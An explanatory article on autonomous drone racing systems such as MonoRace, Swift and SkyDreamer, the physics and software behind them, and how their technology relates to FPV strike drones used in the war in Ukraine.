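# Autonomous racing drones and their military use

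## Racing drones, strike drones and the parts of autonomy

Drone racing is a sport in which pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates as fast as they can. In autonomous drone racing, software on board flies the aircraft using only onboard sensors. Such software has beaten champion human racers since 2022. That year, Ukrainian soldiers also began to put explosives on human-piloted racing drones and crash them into Russian vehicles and shelters. These drones have since become one of the main weapons of the war, and armies would like them to fly and strike without a pilot's radio link.

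Autonomous racing drones and strike drones share an airframe and much of their vocabulary, but racing software has never had to find a target, and a person flies the basic strike drone for the whole flight. How much racing software could improve strike drones depends on which parts of the job a machine does in each case.

### How a quadrotor flies

The aircraft is a quadrotor, or quadcopter, which has a light frame with a motor and propeller at each of its four corners. The propeller blades have a fixed angle, so only the speed of each rotor can change in flight. Two rotors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting forces cancel. If all four speed up, the craft climbs. If the clockwise pair speeds up while the other pair slows down, the nose swings round (yaw). If the rotors on one side speed up, that side rises and the craft tips forwards or backwards (pitch) or sideways (roll).

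Tipping is how a quadrotor gets anywhere. All four propellers push along the same line, the drone's own upward axis, and nothing on board pushes sideways. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has this in its equation for how the drone's velocity changes:

$$\dot{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{q} \odot \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{g}, \qquad \mathbf{c} = [0, 0, c]$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is gravity, $\mathbf{c}$ is thrust divided by mass, and $\mathbf{q}$ is the drone's attitude, which turns the thrust from the drone's frame into the world's. The two zeros mean that the drone can produce thrust along only one of its own axes, so it has to lean to accelerate sideways. If it leans by an angle θ and keeps its height, the upward part of the thrust, c cos θ, must equal g, and the sideways part is g tan θ. At 45 degrees the drone accelerates sideways at g, and its motors have to produce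 about 1.4 times its weight.

Racing quadrotors can do far more than that. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) puts the forces in a race at five or more times the drone's weight. By the same arithmetic, a drone with thrust of five times its weight can lean to 78 degrees, almost on its side, without losing height, and accelerate at nearly five g. Flight near a drone's physical limits of speed, acceleration and turning is called agile flight.

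### What the pilot sees and does

A first-person-view (FPV) pilot wears goggles that show live video from a camera on the drone. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues, 2023) points out that this sets drone racing apart from model aeroplane racing, where pilots usually watch the aircraft itself from the ground. IDSA's *First Person View FPV Drones When Quantity Equals Quality* dates the first amateur drone race to 2011, in Karlsruhe.

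The pilot uses two sticks to give four commands: total thrust, and how fast to roll, pitch and yaw. The pilot controls six quantities with these four commands, three for position and three for orientation. A small computer on the drone, the flight controller, turns the commands into motor speeds many times a second. The camera is fixed rigidly to the frame, so it tilts towards the floor whenever the drone leans forward to speed up. Racers angle the camera upwards to compensate.

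Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, tracked the eyes of 21 experienced pilots as they raced in a simulator that professionals use for training. On average, the pilots' eyes first settled on a gate 1.5 seconds and 16 metres before the drone reached it, and their hands followed their eyes by 220 milliseconds. These figures imply a speed of a little under 40 km/h. At 100 km/h, a drone would cover six metres in those 220 milliseconds. Pilots need years of practice to fly this way, and they mostly learn to steer by where the drone is about to be.

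### From the racecourse to the trenches

Both sides in Ukraine first used consumer quadcopters to watch the enemy and drop grenades. In early 2023 The Economist's *How racing drones are used as improvised missiles in Ukraine* described racing drones that mostly weigh half a kilo or less, can approach 250 km/h and can lift more than their own weight, though a heavy load reduces their speed and flight time. Unlike a drone that drops grenades, a racing drone blows up with its load and cannot be reused, but it can reach places that are protected from above. A video that Ukrainian forces released in 2022 showed one diving through an open doorway into a building that Russian troops had occupied. Euromaidan Press' *FPV drones Ukraine* (2024) dates the first FPV hits on Russian armour by Escadrone, a Ukrainian group, to September 2022.

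The other attraction was the price. The Economist reported that Black Raven, a Ukrainian non-profit group, assembled 20 strike drones from commercial components for about $700 each. A Switchblade 300, a small American munition that does a similar job, cost around $75,000 at the time, more than a hundred times as much. Sources differ on the Switchblade's price, and DroneXL's *Why Are $400 Ukrainian Drones Beating $100,000 American Switchblades?* (2025) gives $100,000 in its title.

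Unit prices overstate the saving from cheap drones, however. DroneXL also reports a Ukrainian military analyst's calculation that an attack on an infantry target costs nearly seven times less with an FPV drone than with a Switchblade 300. That is still a large saving, but much smaller than the hundredfold difference in unit price, presumably because several cheap drones miss, crash or lose their signal for each one that hits.

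The signal was the weak point from the start, because an enemy can jam it and the video breaks up near the ground and inside shelters. In early 2023 Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American think-tank CNA, thought the weapon was still useful because the effect of jamming was patchy. He also noted that Russia's defence ministry had organised a meeting with the Russian Drone Racing Federation.

FPV drone production began with batches of 20 and is now an industry. In RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, from 27 November 2026, the soldier and former member of parliament Yehor Firsov estimates that Ukraine will make eight to nine million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers, fixed-wing craft or interceptors. At the end of 2023 the national plan was for about one million drones. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia plans to build 7.3 million FPV drones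 in 2026. Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* that President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's output of all types of drones at 10 million a year, with a goal of 20 million. All of these numbers come from people with a stake in the war, and the two Ukrainian totals are only roughly consistent, but they agree on the order of magnitude.

By 11 October 2026, Ukraine's defence procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). The title refers to a 370% jump in production, but the figure measures deliveries to one buyer, and 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%.

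Firsov says the number of drones has changed how Russian infantry attacks. Assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war, he says, and now have two to four. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites commanders who attribute up to 70 or 80 percent of casualties to drones of all kinds.

Some of these weapons are still the size of a racing drone. In August 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer F-Drones introduced a strike drone in the five-inch class, which is named for propeller size (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*). The autonomous racer that beat three world-champion pilots in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 had 5.1-inch propellers (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*).

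### Strike drones, loitering munitions and interceptors

News reports use several names for small armed drones, often interchangeably. A strike drone, or kamikaze drone, carries an explosive and destroys itself when it hits. SkyFall's Shrike 10, a $400 FPV drone, is a strike drone. In July 2026, the company announced that a Shrike had destroyed a $19 million Russian Mi-28 helicopter, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces confirmed the attack (Chiu, 2026, *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*).

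A loitering munition can wait or search over an area before it dives on a target. The Switchblade 300 is the usual example. The Economist treats "kamikaze drone" and "loitering munition" as synonyms, and the categories overlap, since a loitering munition also destroys itself. Its ability to wait distinguishes it from an FPV drone, whose pilot typically sets out towards a target that the crew of a reconnaissance drone has already found.

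An interceptor drone hits or catches other drones in the air. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, pays for interceptors that cost under $2,000 each and reports that they bring down Gerans, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136 long-range attack drone.

### Five tasks that go by one name

None of these labels indicates how autonomous a drone is. A Shrike or a Switchblade could have a lot of software on board or very little. The word "autonomous" also covers at least five tasks that engineers can solve separately: stabilising the craft, navigating, avoiding obstacles, recognising a target and deciding to attack it.

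Stabilising means holding the drone at the orientation, or the rate of turn, that the pilot or navigation software has commanded. Without correction, a quadrotor tips over within moments because no two motors produce exactly the same thrust. The drone corrects itself using an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that measures acceleration and rotation. Kaufmann and colleagues compare the IMU to the human sense of balance, which doesn't help an FPV pilot because the pilot sits on the ground and can't feel the drone move. Every FPV drone has automatic stabilisation, including the cheapest weapon.

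To navigate, a drone needs to work out its position, speed and attitude from its own sensors, a task engineers call state estimation. In principle, it could add up the IMU's acceleration readings to get speed, then add up the speeds to get position, but small errors add up too. If the sensor reads 0.1 metres per second squared too high, the position error grows with the square of the elapsed time, from five centimetres after one second to 80 centimetres after four. That is enough for a drone aiming for the middle of one of Abu Dhabi's 1.5-metre gates to hit the frame. A camera corrects the drift by tracking fixed features, but it delivers perhaps 30 pictures a second and is less reliable in poor light, in front of blank walls or when motion blurs the image. Hanover and colleagues describe the combination of the two sensors as the standard choice for flying vehicles, since each compensates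 for the other's weaknesses.

In the fastest racing drones, a trained neural network called a policy then turns the estimated state (or, in some designs, the camera image itself) into flight commands. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning. The network flies a simulated drone, and each attempt earns a score, called the reward. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network so that commands that led to high scores become more likely. For their racing drone Swift, Kaufmann and colleagues rewarded progress towards the next gate. They also rewarded keeping that gate in the camera's view, because the drone needs to see gates to estimate its position.

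A drone that can fly through gates at racing speed often can't avoid obstacles. Bahnam's team won the time trial and the contest against human pilots in Abu Dhabi, but came only third when four autonomous drones flew at once. Its drone was more than twice as fast as the slowest drone in that race, but lost because it had no means of avoiding the others. Swift lost ten races against human champions, four of them because it collided with the opponent, whose position was not among its inputs. Both systems had a map of the course. To avoid obstacles, a drone must detect and steer around things that are not on any map, which other research drones do at speed in forests.

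A drone can fly well through a forest without being able to recognise a target. Racing drones do recognise one kind of object, the gate, using a neural network that finds it in the image. But a gate has a known shape and size and stands in plain view at a mapped position. A military target may be camouflaged, may look much like a civilian vehicle, and may be a person whose status depends on what he is doing. *On Your Own* (2025) presents another professional-level racing system and lists its components as vision, state estimation and control, which are all that a race requires.

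The decision to attack is also separate. Software may label an object "tank" with 95 percent confidence, but the label leads to an attack only if somebody has connected it to a trigger, and that person can set the conditions well before the flight. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* quotes a Ukrainian officer on small swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves: "You set the target and they do the rest." A human still makes the decision in that case, but makes it early. In the strict sense, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. It need not fly well, or fly at all. An anti-personnel mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, but once laid, it explodes without anyone deciding that it should.

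| Task | FPV strike drone with a pilot | MonoRace in Abu Dhabi | Research drone in an unmapped forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising | Software | Software | Software |
| Navigating | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Avoiding obstacles | Pilot | Nobody | Software |
| Recognising a target | Pilot | No targets | No targets |
| Deciding to attack | Pilot | No weapon | No weapon |

When a jammer cuts the radio link, a piloted strike drone can still stabilise itself but loses every function that depended on its pilot. This usually happens in the last seconds before impact, when the drone is low and close to the enemy, and armies want software for that moment above all. The cheapest remedy is terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already marked. It doesn't require the flying skill of a racing champion or the ability to choose targets.

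## How an autonomous drone races at 100 km/h

The drone that won in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 flew with MonoRace, software from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. It had one camera, an inertial measurement unit (IMU) and no outside help, and it reached a top speed of 28.23 metres per second (about 102 km/h) on the course. The camera took 90 pictures a second, so at top speed the drone moved 31 centimetres between pictures. The policy sent new commands to the motors 500 times a second, so the drone moved less than six centimetres between commands.

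The 966-gram drone does all its processing on board. A small Nvidia computer analyses the pictures, and the policy runs on the flight controller.

### From picture to position

MonoRace's first step is to crop the picture from the drone's camera. The camera has a very wide view, 155 by 115 degrees, and each picture measures 820 by 616 pixels, too many for the onboard computer to analyse 90 times a second. MonoRace therefore analyses only a square of 384 by 384 pixels, about 29 percent of the total. It uses a rough estimate of the drone's position to predict where the next gates should appear, and cuts out that part. If a gate is too close to fit into the square, the software shrinks the picture first. Bahnam and colleagues compared this method with shrinking every picture to the same size. On their three fastest successful flights, cropping found 36 percent more gate corners, mainly because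 distant gates stayed large enough to recognise.

A neural network called GateNet then labels each pixel as "gate" or "not gate", a task known as segmentation. This produces a black-and-white mask of the gates in view. The team trained GateNet on about seven synthetic pictures for every real one. They made the synthetic ones by pasting gates onto photographs of warehouses, car parks and empty halls, then changing the colours and adding blur and noise. This saved them from labelling thousands of pictures by hand.

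The masks often have ragged edges or rounded corners, and a corner that is off by a few pixels can shift the estimated position a long way. MonoRace therefore finds corners by fitting straight lines to the edges of the mask, extending them and taking the points where they cross. It then compares these points with the predicted corner positions and discards any that don't fit.

All the gates have the same known size. A gate looks half as wide from twice as far away, and it looks squashed from one side, so the software can use at least four corners to calculate the camera's position and orientation relative to the gate. Engineers call this calculation Perspective-n-Point, where n is the number of points. The software then uses the drone's map of the gates to convert the result into a position in the hall.

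The answer gets worse with distance. MonoRace assumes the following error in each position it calculates this way:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{0.02\, d^2}{N_c^2\, N_g}$$

Here σ is the typical error in metres, d the distance to the gate, $N_c$ the number of corners found and $N_g$ the number of gates they belong to. The typical error is seven centimetres at four metres from one gate with all eight corners in view (four on the inside of the frame and four on the outside), and 35 centimetres at ten metres with only four corners. Corners from a second gate help a lot. In one example, adding a single corner from the next gate changed the estimate of the drone's heading by about two degrees, enough to put a drone 70 centimetres off its line after 20 metres.

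### Filling the gaps between pictures

On the fastest successful flight, only 963 of 1,620 pictures contained enough corners to calculate a position. Between those pictures the drone depends on its IMU, which measures acceleration 1,000 times a second but drifts. A Kalman filter combines the two. This is a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the drone's state, along with a figure for how uncertain that estimate is. Each IMU reading moves the estimate forward and makes it a little less certain. Each position from the camera then pulls the estimate towards itself:

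$$x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z - x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

In this one-dimensional version, x is the filter's estimate, z is the position from the camera, and P and R are the squares of their typical errors. If the estimate has drifted until its typical error is 20 centimetres, a camera position with a typical error of seven centimetres gets a weight K of 0.89, and the estimate moves almost all the way to it. If the camera's typical error is 35 centimetres, K is 0.25 and the estimate moves a quarter of the way. The filter ignores any camera position that is implausibly far from the estimate.

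Each picture is also out of date by the time the software has processed it. In the team's simulations the delay was 17 milliseconds, during which a drone at top speed moves 48 centimetres. The filter therefore applies each position estimate from the camera to the moment the camera took the picture, then updates it using all the IMU readings since then. This reduced the typical position error in simulation from 29 centimetres to 10.

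### From position to propellers

The filter's estimate goes to the policy, a tiny neural network with 24 inputs, three layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. It has only about 10,000 trained numbers. The inputs include the drone's position, speed and orientation relative to the next gate, the direction of the gate after that, and the speed of each rotor. The outputs are commands for the four motors.

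Most racing software, like a human pilot, leaves control of the motors to the flight controller. MonoRace's policy controls the motors directly and can take one from zero to full power in two milliseconds. Bahnam's team thinks direct control is faster because conventional flight controllers behave unpredictably when the motors are close to their limits. The idea came from research on landing spacecraft, and the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) traces it to its own Advanced Concepts Team.

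The policy doesn't follow a planned path. Every two milliseconds it computes new commands from wherever the drone is, so after a disturbance it continues from there. It also has to determine when to slow down. The drone's thrust could reach about seven times its weight, so its tightest level turn at 28.23 metres per second has a radius of almost 12 metres. A U-turn at that speed would be more than 23 metres across, but the course is only 18 metres wide.

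### Learning to race in a simulator

The policy learned all of this in simulation, by reinforcement learning. Some simulated flights began on the ground near the first gate and others at a random point in the hall, so that the policy also got practice in situations that a good pilot would rarely be in. The main part of the reward, in most of the policies the team trained, was for progress:

$$r_{\text{prog}} = \lambda \min\left(d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{now}},\; v_{\max}\Delta t\right)$$

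The two distances are from the drone to the centre of the next gate, one time step ago and now. The drone earns a reward for getting closer, up to a cap set by the second term. For policies meant to be safe rather than fast, the team set $v_{\max}$ low, so flying faster than that earned no more progress reward.

Depending on the policy, the reward also included a bonus for each gate and penalties for crashing, passing a gate off-centre, spinning quickly and pointing the camera more than 60 degrees away from the next gate. The team added another penalty, for sudden changes in the motor commands, after an early policy overheated the motors by switching them almost constantly between minimum and maximum power. This probably worked well in the simulator, which didn't model motor heat.

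The simulator treated the drone as a point and made the gate openings only 40 to 55 centimetres wide, compared with 1.5 metres in the hall. The narrower openings presumably left room for the size of the real drone and for errors in its estimated position.

No simulator matches a real drone exactly, especially at 100 km/h, where the airflow is hard to model. MonoRace therefore uses domain randomisation, which changes the simulated drone's properties for every flight. For most of the policies, the team varied properties such as thrust, drag and motor response by 30 to 50 percent in either direction. A policy that can fly all of these drones has a good chance of flying the real one. On the fastest real flight, the measured forces and motor speeds often differed widely from the team's starting values, sometimes by more than 30 percent, but the drone still completed the course.

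More robust policies fly slower, because a policy that has to work with weak motors can't make full use of strong ones. The team named its policies after their best times in seconds, from M16 to M23. The more robust M23 trained with thrust that varied by 50 percent, and the faster M16 with 15 percent. The simulator predicted the policies' real times well but was much worse at predicting crashes, because it didn't reproduce the vision system's mistakes.

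### Flying with bad sensors

Several of the real crashes began with accelerometer errors. The sensor could measure up to 16 g, but hard turns combined with vibration exceeded that limit and made its readings wildly wrong. The Kalman filter used these readings uncorrected and lost track of the drone. To correct this, the team compared each reading with the acceleration that the simulator's equations predicted from the motor speeds. If the two differed by more than 22 metres per second squared, the filter used the prediction and relied more on the camera. M17 crashed on two of four flights without this correction and completed all three flights with it. Seven flights are very few, but the flight logs also show that the corrected filter would have tracked the drone properly in the two crashes.

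The camera's long cable also bent under load and picked up interference from other electronics, which filled parts of the pictures with purple bars. The drone completed both laps with half of its pictures damaged. On a flight with 75 percent of its pictures damaged, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture, passed through one gate and hit the next.

A third problem was that the camera sat on a flexible plastic mount, so each crash or repair left it pointing in a slightly different direction. In a laboratory, engineers would measure this with a motion-capture system, which uses external cameras to track the drone precisely. The hall in Abu Dhabi had no such system, and the rules forbade outside aids. Bahnam's team flew the course with one of its safer policies and compared where the gates appeared in the recorded images with where they should have appeared. A program then adjusted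 its estimate of the camera's angles until the two matched as closely as possible. In simulated tests, the remaining error was less than one degree.

### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

The race took place on 11 and 12 April 2025, though some reports give other dates. TU Delft's announcement dates the victory to "Saturday, April 14", but 14 April was a Monday. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the race in November 2025. That article appeared on 14 October 2026, the day *Science Robotics* published the MonoRace paper.

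The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League, which runs races for human pilots, organised the championship. They supplied identical drones to the autonomous teams and did not let anybody modify or precisely measure the course. Fourteen teams qualified for the final week, according to the Technology Innovation Institute's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise*. The course had 11 gates, and one of its hardest parts was a "split-S", in which the drone flies through an upper gate and immediately dives back through a second gate underneath. A run was two laps, timed from when the drone first passed through gate 1 to when it passed through gate 11 for the second time.

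Besides the time trial and the knockout against human pilots, MonoRace won a drag race along an 83-metre straight. Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot* reports that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) of Abu Dhabi won the race between four autonomous drones. MonoRace's best time over the two laps was 16.56 seconds. A lap is about 170 metres, so the drone averaged roughly 20 metres per second and flew well below its top speed for much of the run.

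The knockout made the news. In the quarter-final, MonoRace finished in 17.18 seconds and its opponent, who raced as Vicent, did not record a finish. For the semi-final the team switched from M17 to the faster M16, which finished in 16.59 seconds on the organisers' clock. (The 16.56 seconds come from the drone's own estimate of the same kind of run.) Its human opponent, Killian Rousseau, did not record a finish. Neither side has a finishing time for the final, against a pilot called Yuki, but the organisers named the TU Delft team the winner. When Swift raced human pilots in 2022, the drone that had got further won if both crashed, and a similar rule may have decided the final.

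None of the three world champions completed the course against MonoRace, so their times in other heats are better evidence that the machine was faster. The best time by any human in the knockout was 19.14 seconds, about two and a half seconds slower than M16. MonoRace was also much faster than the other machines. The drones of KAIST, a South Korean university, and of a team called Fly for Future did not finish their quarter-finals and lost to people who took 23 or 24 seconds.

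M16 and M17 were risky choices. The most reliable policy, M23, completed 88.4 percent of 43 flights, and most of its failures involved hardware or unfinished software. M17 completed only five of seven flights, but a policy exactly as reliable as M23 would do that badly or worse about one time in five. The figures are consistent with faster policies being less reliable, but they don't prove it.

### Swift and SkyDreamer

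Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat human champions, in 2022 races that Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023. It won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also flew the fastest race, by half a second. Of its ten losses, eight came from hitting a gate or the other drone, and two from being slower.

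Like MonoRace, Swift found gates in the camera image and used a Kalman filter and a small policy. But its position was easier to estimate because it carried a ready-made stereo tracking camera, with two lenses and its own IMU. The camera estimated the drone's movement 100 times a second by following features in the surroundings, so Swift needed the gates only to correct the drift. Swift's policy gave the same commands as a human pilot, thrust and rates of turn, rather than controlling the motors directly.

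The bigger difference is in the training. Kaufmann's team trained a first policy in simulation for 50 minutes, then flew the real course for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. The team used these recordings to learn how the real drone and its sensors differed from the simulated ones, added the differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift used only onboard sensors during the races, but without the motion-capture hall the team would have had no data for correcting the simulator.

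Kaufmann's team had also tested domain randomisation in simulation, but the policy trained that way did not complete a single lap with realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise. Three years later, the method worked for MonoRace on a real course. Direct control of the motors may be part of the reason. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) points out that a motor's response is generally easier to simulate than the complicated behaviour of a flight controller. That would have left less room for error in MonoRace's simulator.

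Swift had an advantage over human pilots partly because it reacted faster. It took 40 milliseconds to go from sensing to acting, in which time a drone flying at 22 metres per second moves 88 centimetres. Expert pilots take 220 milliseconds. Swift also left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier than the humans on average, and it flew tighter turns. The humans had a faster camera, which took 120 pictures a second to Swift's 30. The pilots could also tell how the race was going and slow down to fly more safely when they had a clear lead, whereas Swift flew as fast as it could whatever its opponent did.

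SkyDreamer, also from TU Delft, removes most of the steps between the picture and the motors, including the corner finder, the geometric calculation and the Kalman filter. GateNet still turns each picture into a gate mask, which the software reduces to 64 by 64 pixels, so the pixels in "from pixels to motors" already show where the gates are. The mask then goes into a neural network along with the drone's rates of turn and rotor speeds. The network doesn't use accelerometer data, since MonoRace had shown how badly that sensor performs in hard turns.

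SkyDreamer is built around a world model, a network that learns to predict how the situation will change after each motor command. The policy practises inside the world model, in imagined flights of 16 steps, or 0.18 seconds. This saves a lot of computing because the simulator doesn't have to render an image for every step. During training, the world model also learns to estimate the drone's true position and speed, the camera's angle, and physical properties such as the motors' top speed. Engineers can read these estimates during a flight and see where they went wrong, which is normally difficult when the system is a single large network.

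SkyDreamer worked out its camera angle in flight, so it didn't need recalibrating after a knock to the mount. As the battery ran down, it detected that the motors were weaker and changed its path. It also learned to keep gates in view without any reward for doing so. It reached a top speed of 21 metres per second and accelerations of 6 g. Earlier systems of this type did some of their computing off the drone, and their developers limited their power. Verraest's team thinks SkyDreamer is probably at champion level, based on its speed and acceleration rather than a series of races against people.

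### Nine years of top speeds

Autonomous drone racing began at walking pace. The first competitions, from 2016 to 2019, were part of IROS, an academic robotics conference.

| Year | Race or system | Top speed (m/s) | Top speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | IROS, Daejeon | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2017 | IROS, Vancouver | 0.7 | 3 |
| 2018 | IROS, Madrid | 2.0 | 7 |
| 2019 | IROS, Macau | 2.5 | 9 |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot, winning drone (TU Delft) | 9.2 | 33 |
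| 2022 | Swift | about 22 | 79 |
| 2025 | MonoRace | 28.23 | 102 |

The numbers, which Bahnam and colleagues collected, come from different courses, and a long straight allows a higher top speed than a tight loop. Swift flew in a space of 30 by 30 metres, and MonoRace flew on a course 76 metres long. The 47-fold increase since 2016 is not all due to better software, but a longer course could explain only a small part of it. Progress against human pilots is just as clear. In 2019 the two best AlphaPilot teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot, but three years later Swift was winning most of its races.

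MonoRace reached 28.23 metres per second (about 102 km/h), which was, as far as its developers knew, the fastest flight by an autonomous drone that did all its sensing and computing on board. That is not especially fast for a racing drone, since human pilots usually race at 60 to 100 miles per hour (about 97 to 160 km/h), according to DeGeurin. MonoRace's advantage in Abu Dhabi was getting round a cramped course, where no drone could stay at top speed for long.

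New teams can now catch up quickly. According to TU Wien Informatics, when Team FlyBy was preparing for the next season in Abu Dhabi, its drones typically flew at two or three metres per second in October, about the speed the IROS races had reached by 2019. By the end of November they were approaching 17 metres per second.

### The 2026 season

The second championship took place on 21 and 22 January 2026, with a prize pool of $600,000, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Drone Championship highlights advances in autonomous flight*. This time the human, South Korean world champion Minchan Kim, beat TII Racing's drone by five heats to four.

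A few months earlier, TII's team had described a racing system for halls without motion capture in *On Your Own*. tbreak's *Man vs Machine* reports that the team's drone was the fastest autonomous entry and set the best lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds. In the final it often took the lead. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, writes that in the early heats Kim let the drone go ahead, flew clean laps and waited for it to crash. It crashed rarely, but often enough to leave the score at four heats each. In the deciding heat the drone clipped a gate and didn't recover, so Kim won.

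Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher on the TII team, thought the ability to recover from a fall made the difference. Kim's drone also fell during the contest, but he got it flying again, which the TII drone could not do. Swift had the same weakness in 2022 because it had not been trained to recover from a crash.

The final was close at five heats to four, and one more clean lap would have reversed the result. This score and Swift's 15 wins in 25 races suggest that the best autonomous drones are faster than champion pilots over a lap but crash often enough to lose a large share of their races. City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), which carries the organiser's press release, also describes the margins as narrow. The organiser has an interest in making the contest sound exciting, but the scores support this description.

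Seeing the drone in front of him made Kim nervous, he said afterwards, and the air behind it was turbulent. Another experiment suggests that this kind of pressure hurts a pilot's performance. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes races between Marvin Schaepper, then a five-time Swiss champion, and new policies on the course that Swift had used. Alone, he completed all ten of his time trials. In five duels with an autonomous drone, he completed an average of only 53 percent of the race, because he was usually behind and took growing risks to catch up. The same thing may have happened to MonoRace's opponents in 2025.

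### Other drones

MonoRace cannot detect other drones, but this hardly matters in a duel if it starts well and stays in front. In the four-drone race of 2025, it took off first, caught up with slower drones and flew into one of them. In the four-drone race of 2026, two drones clipped gates and a third spiralled off the course within seconds, while the fourth completed the course.

Geles and colleagues found that policies trained to fly alone often collide when they race each other. In simulated races between four copies of one such policy, all four chose the same line, and the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85 percent. The team then trained policies against varied opponents, including older versions of themselves, and simulated the turbulence below each drone. The new policies learned to block opponents and to hold back when overtaking was unsafe. They crashed half as often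 as the policies trained alone and were only 0.03 seconds slower per lap. On the real course they reached 22 metres per second. When three of them raced Schaepper at once, they completed 92 percent of the race on average and he completed 58 percent.

However, a motion-capture system gave each of these drones its own position, and each policy received the relative positions and speeds of all its competitors. A racing drone in Abu Dhabi would have to get that information from one camera, although a competitor is small and fast and may be behind it or hidden by a gate. At the same time, it would have to use the same camera and computer to find its own position. Bahnam's team names this as the main challenge, since anything that slows down image processing also makes the drone's position estimate less accurate.

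### Known gates on a known course

All of these systems depend on gates. In MonoRace, the gates are the drone's only landmarks, and the corner finder works only if they are rectangular. A human pilot can fly through a round gate without any practice, but MonoRace would need a new vision system and a new way to check it, because the current check compares images with gates of a known shape. SkyDreamer doesn't need corners, but it still needs a mask of the gates and a list of their positions.

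Lighting matters too. Kaufmann's team warned that Swift's vision system could fail if the hall looked different from how it had in training, and Al Shehhi named unfamiliar lighting as a problem for TII's drone in 2026. Varied training pictures, like those MonoRace uses, make such failures less likely. But MonoRace's policy still receives no information about how uncertain its position estimate is, so it can't slow down when the drone has lost sight of the gates.

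The AI Grand Prix, a new competition in the United States, removed one of these supports in 2026. Teams did not know beforehand exactly where the gates would be. The organisers also told them to expect obstacles and visual "distractions", but promised consistent lighting. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that about 3,000 teams entered and 15 reached the semi-final in California. One drone, from a Kazakhstani team, set off at full speed and crashed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team Remānguys had its drone find a gate, fly carefully through it and only then look for the next one. Štěpán Kaiser, the team's chief executive, compared this to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat. The approach was good enough for the team to finish ninth and qualify for the final.

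## Fast flight among unmapped obstacles

MonoRace and Swift both raced with a map that gave the position of every gate, so they could steer toward the next gate even when it was out of the camera's view. A drone in a forest or a collapsed building has no such map. It can't react to an obstacle until one of its sensors detects it, which limits how fast it can safely fly.

### Sensing range and speed

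Suppose a drone flying at speed v detects a wall at distance d. It takes a time t to react, during which it covers a distance vt, and then brakes with deceleration a, which takes another v²/(2a). It stops just in time if

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad} - at$$

A drone with a sensing range of 10 metres, a delay of 0.05 seconds and a deceleration of 20 metres per second squared (about two g) can fly at up to about 19 metres per second, or 68 km/h, and still stop before hitting an obstacle. Halving the range lowers this limit by six metres per second, while doubling the delay lowers it by one. With the same delay and deceleration, a drone would have to see more than 21 metres ahead to fly at MonoRace's top speed of 28.23 metres per second.

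If the obstacle is a tree rather than a wall, the drone can go round it without slowing down. Moving sideways by a distance s with acceleration a takes a time of √(2s/a), so the highest safe speed is

$$v = \frac{d}{t + \sqrt{2s/a}}$$

| Sensing range | Limit if the drone brakes | Limit if it swerves by 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 13 m/s | 14 m/s |
| 10 m | 19 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 20 m | 27 m/s | 55 m/s |

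A faster drone takes longer to stop, but the time it needs to swerve depends on the obstacle's width, not the drone's speed. If the drone can sense obstacles 10 metres away, swerving is better than braking whenever it has to move less than about 2.3 metres sideways. But swerving works only if the space beside and behind the obstacle is free, which the drone may not know.

These formulas leave out the time a quadrotor needs to lean over before it can accelerate sideways. Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, included this time for a drone that detects a pole 1.5 metres wide from six metres away. Rolling to the best angle, about 65 degrees, takes an eighth of a second, and the calculated speed limit is 13.5 metres per second. In simulation, with perfect distance measurements, their own drone always avoided the pole at up to seven metres per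 second, but only 60 percent of the time at ten.

### Imitating a planner that sees everything

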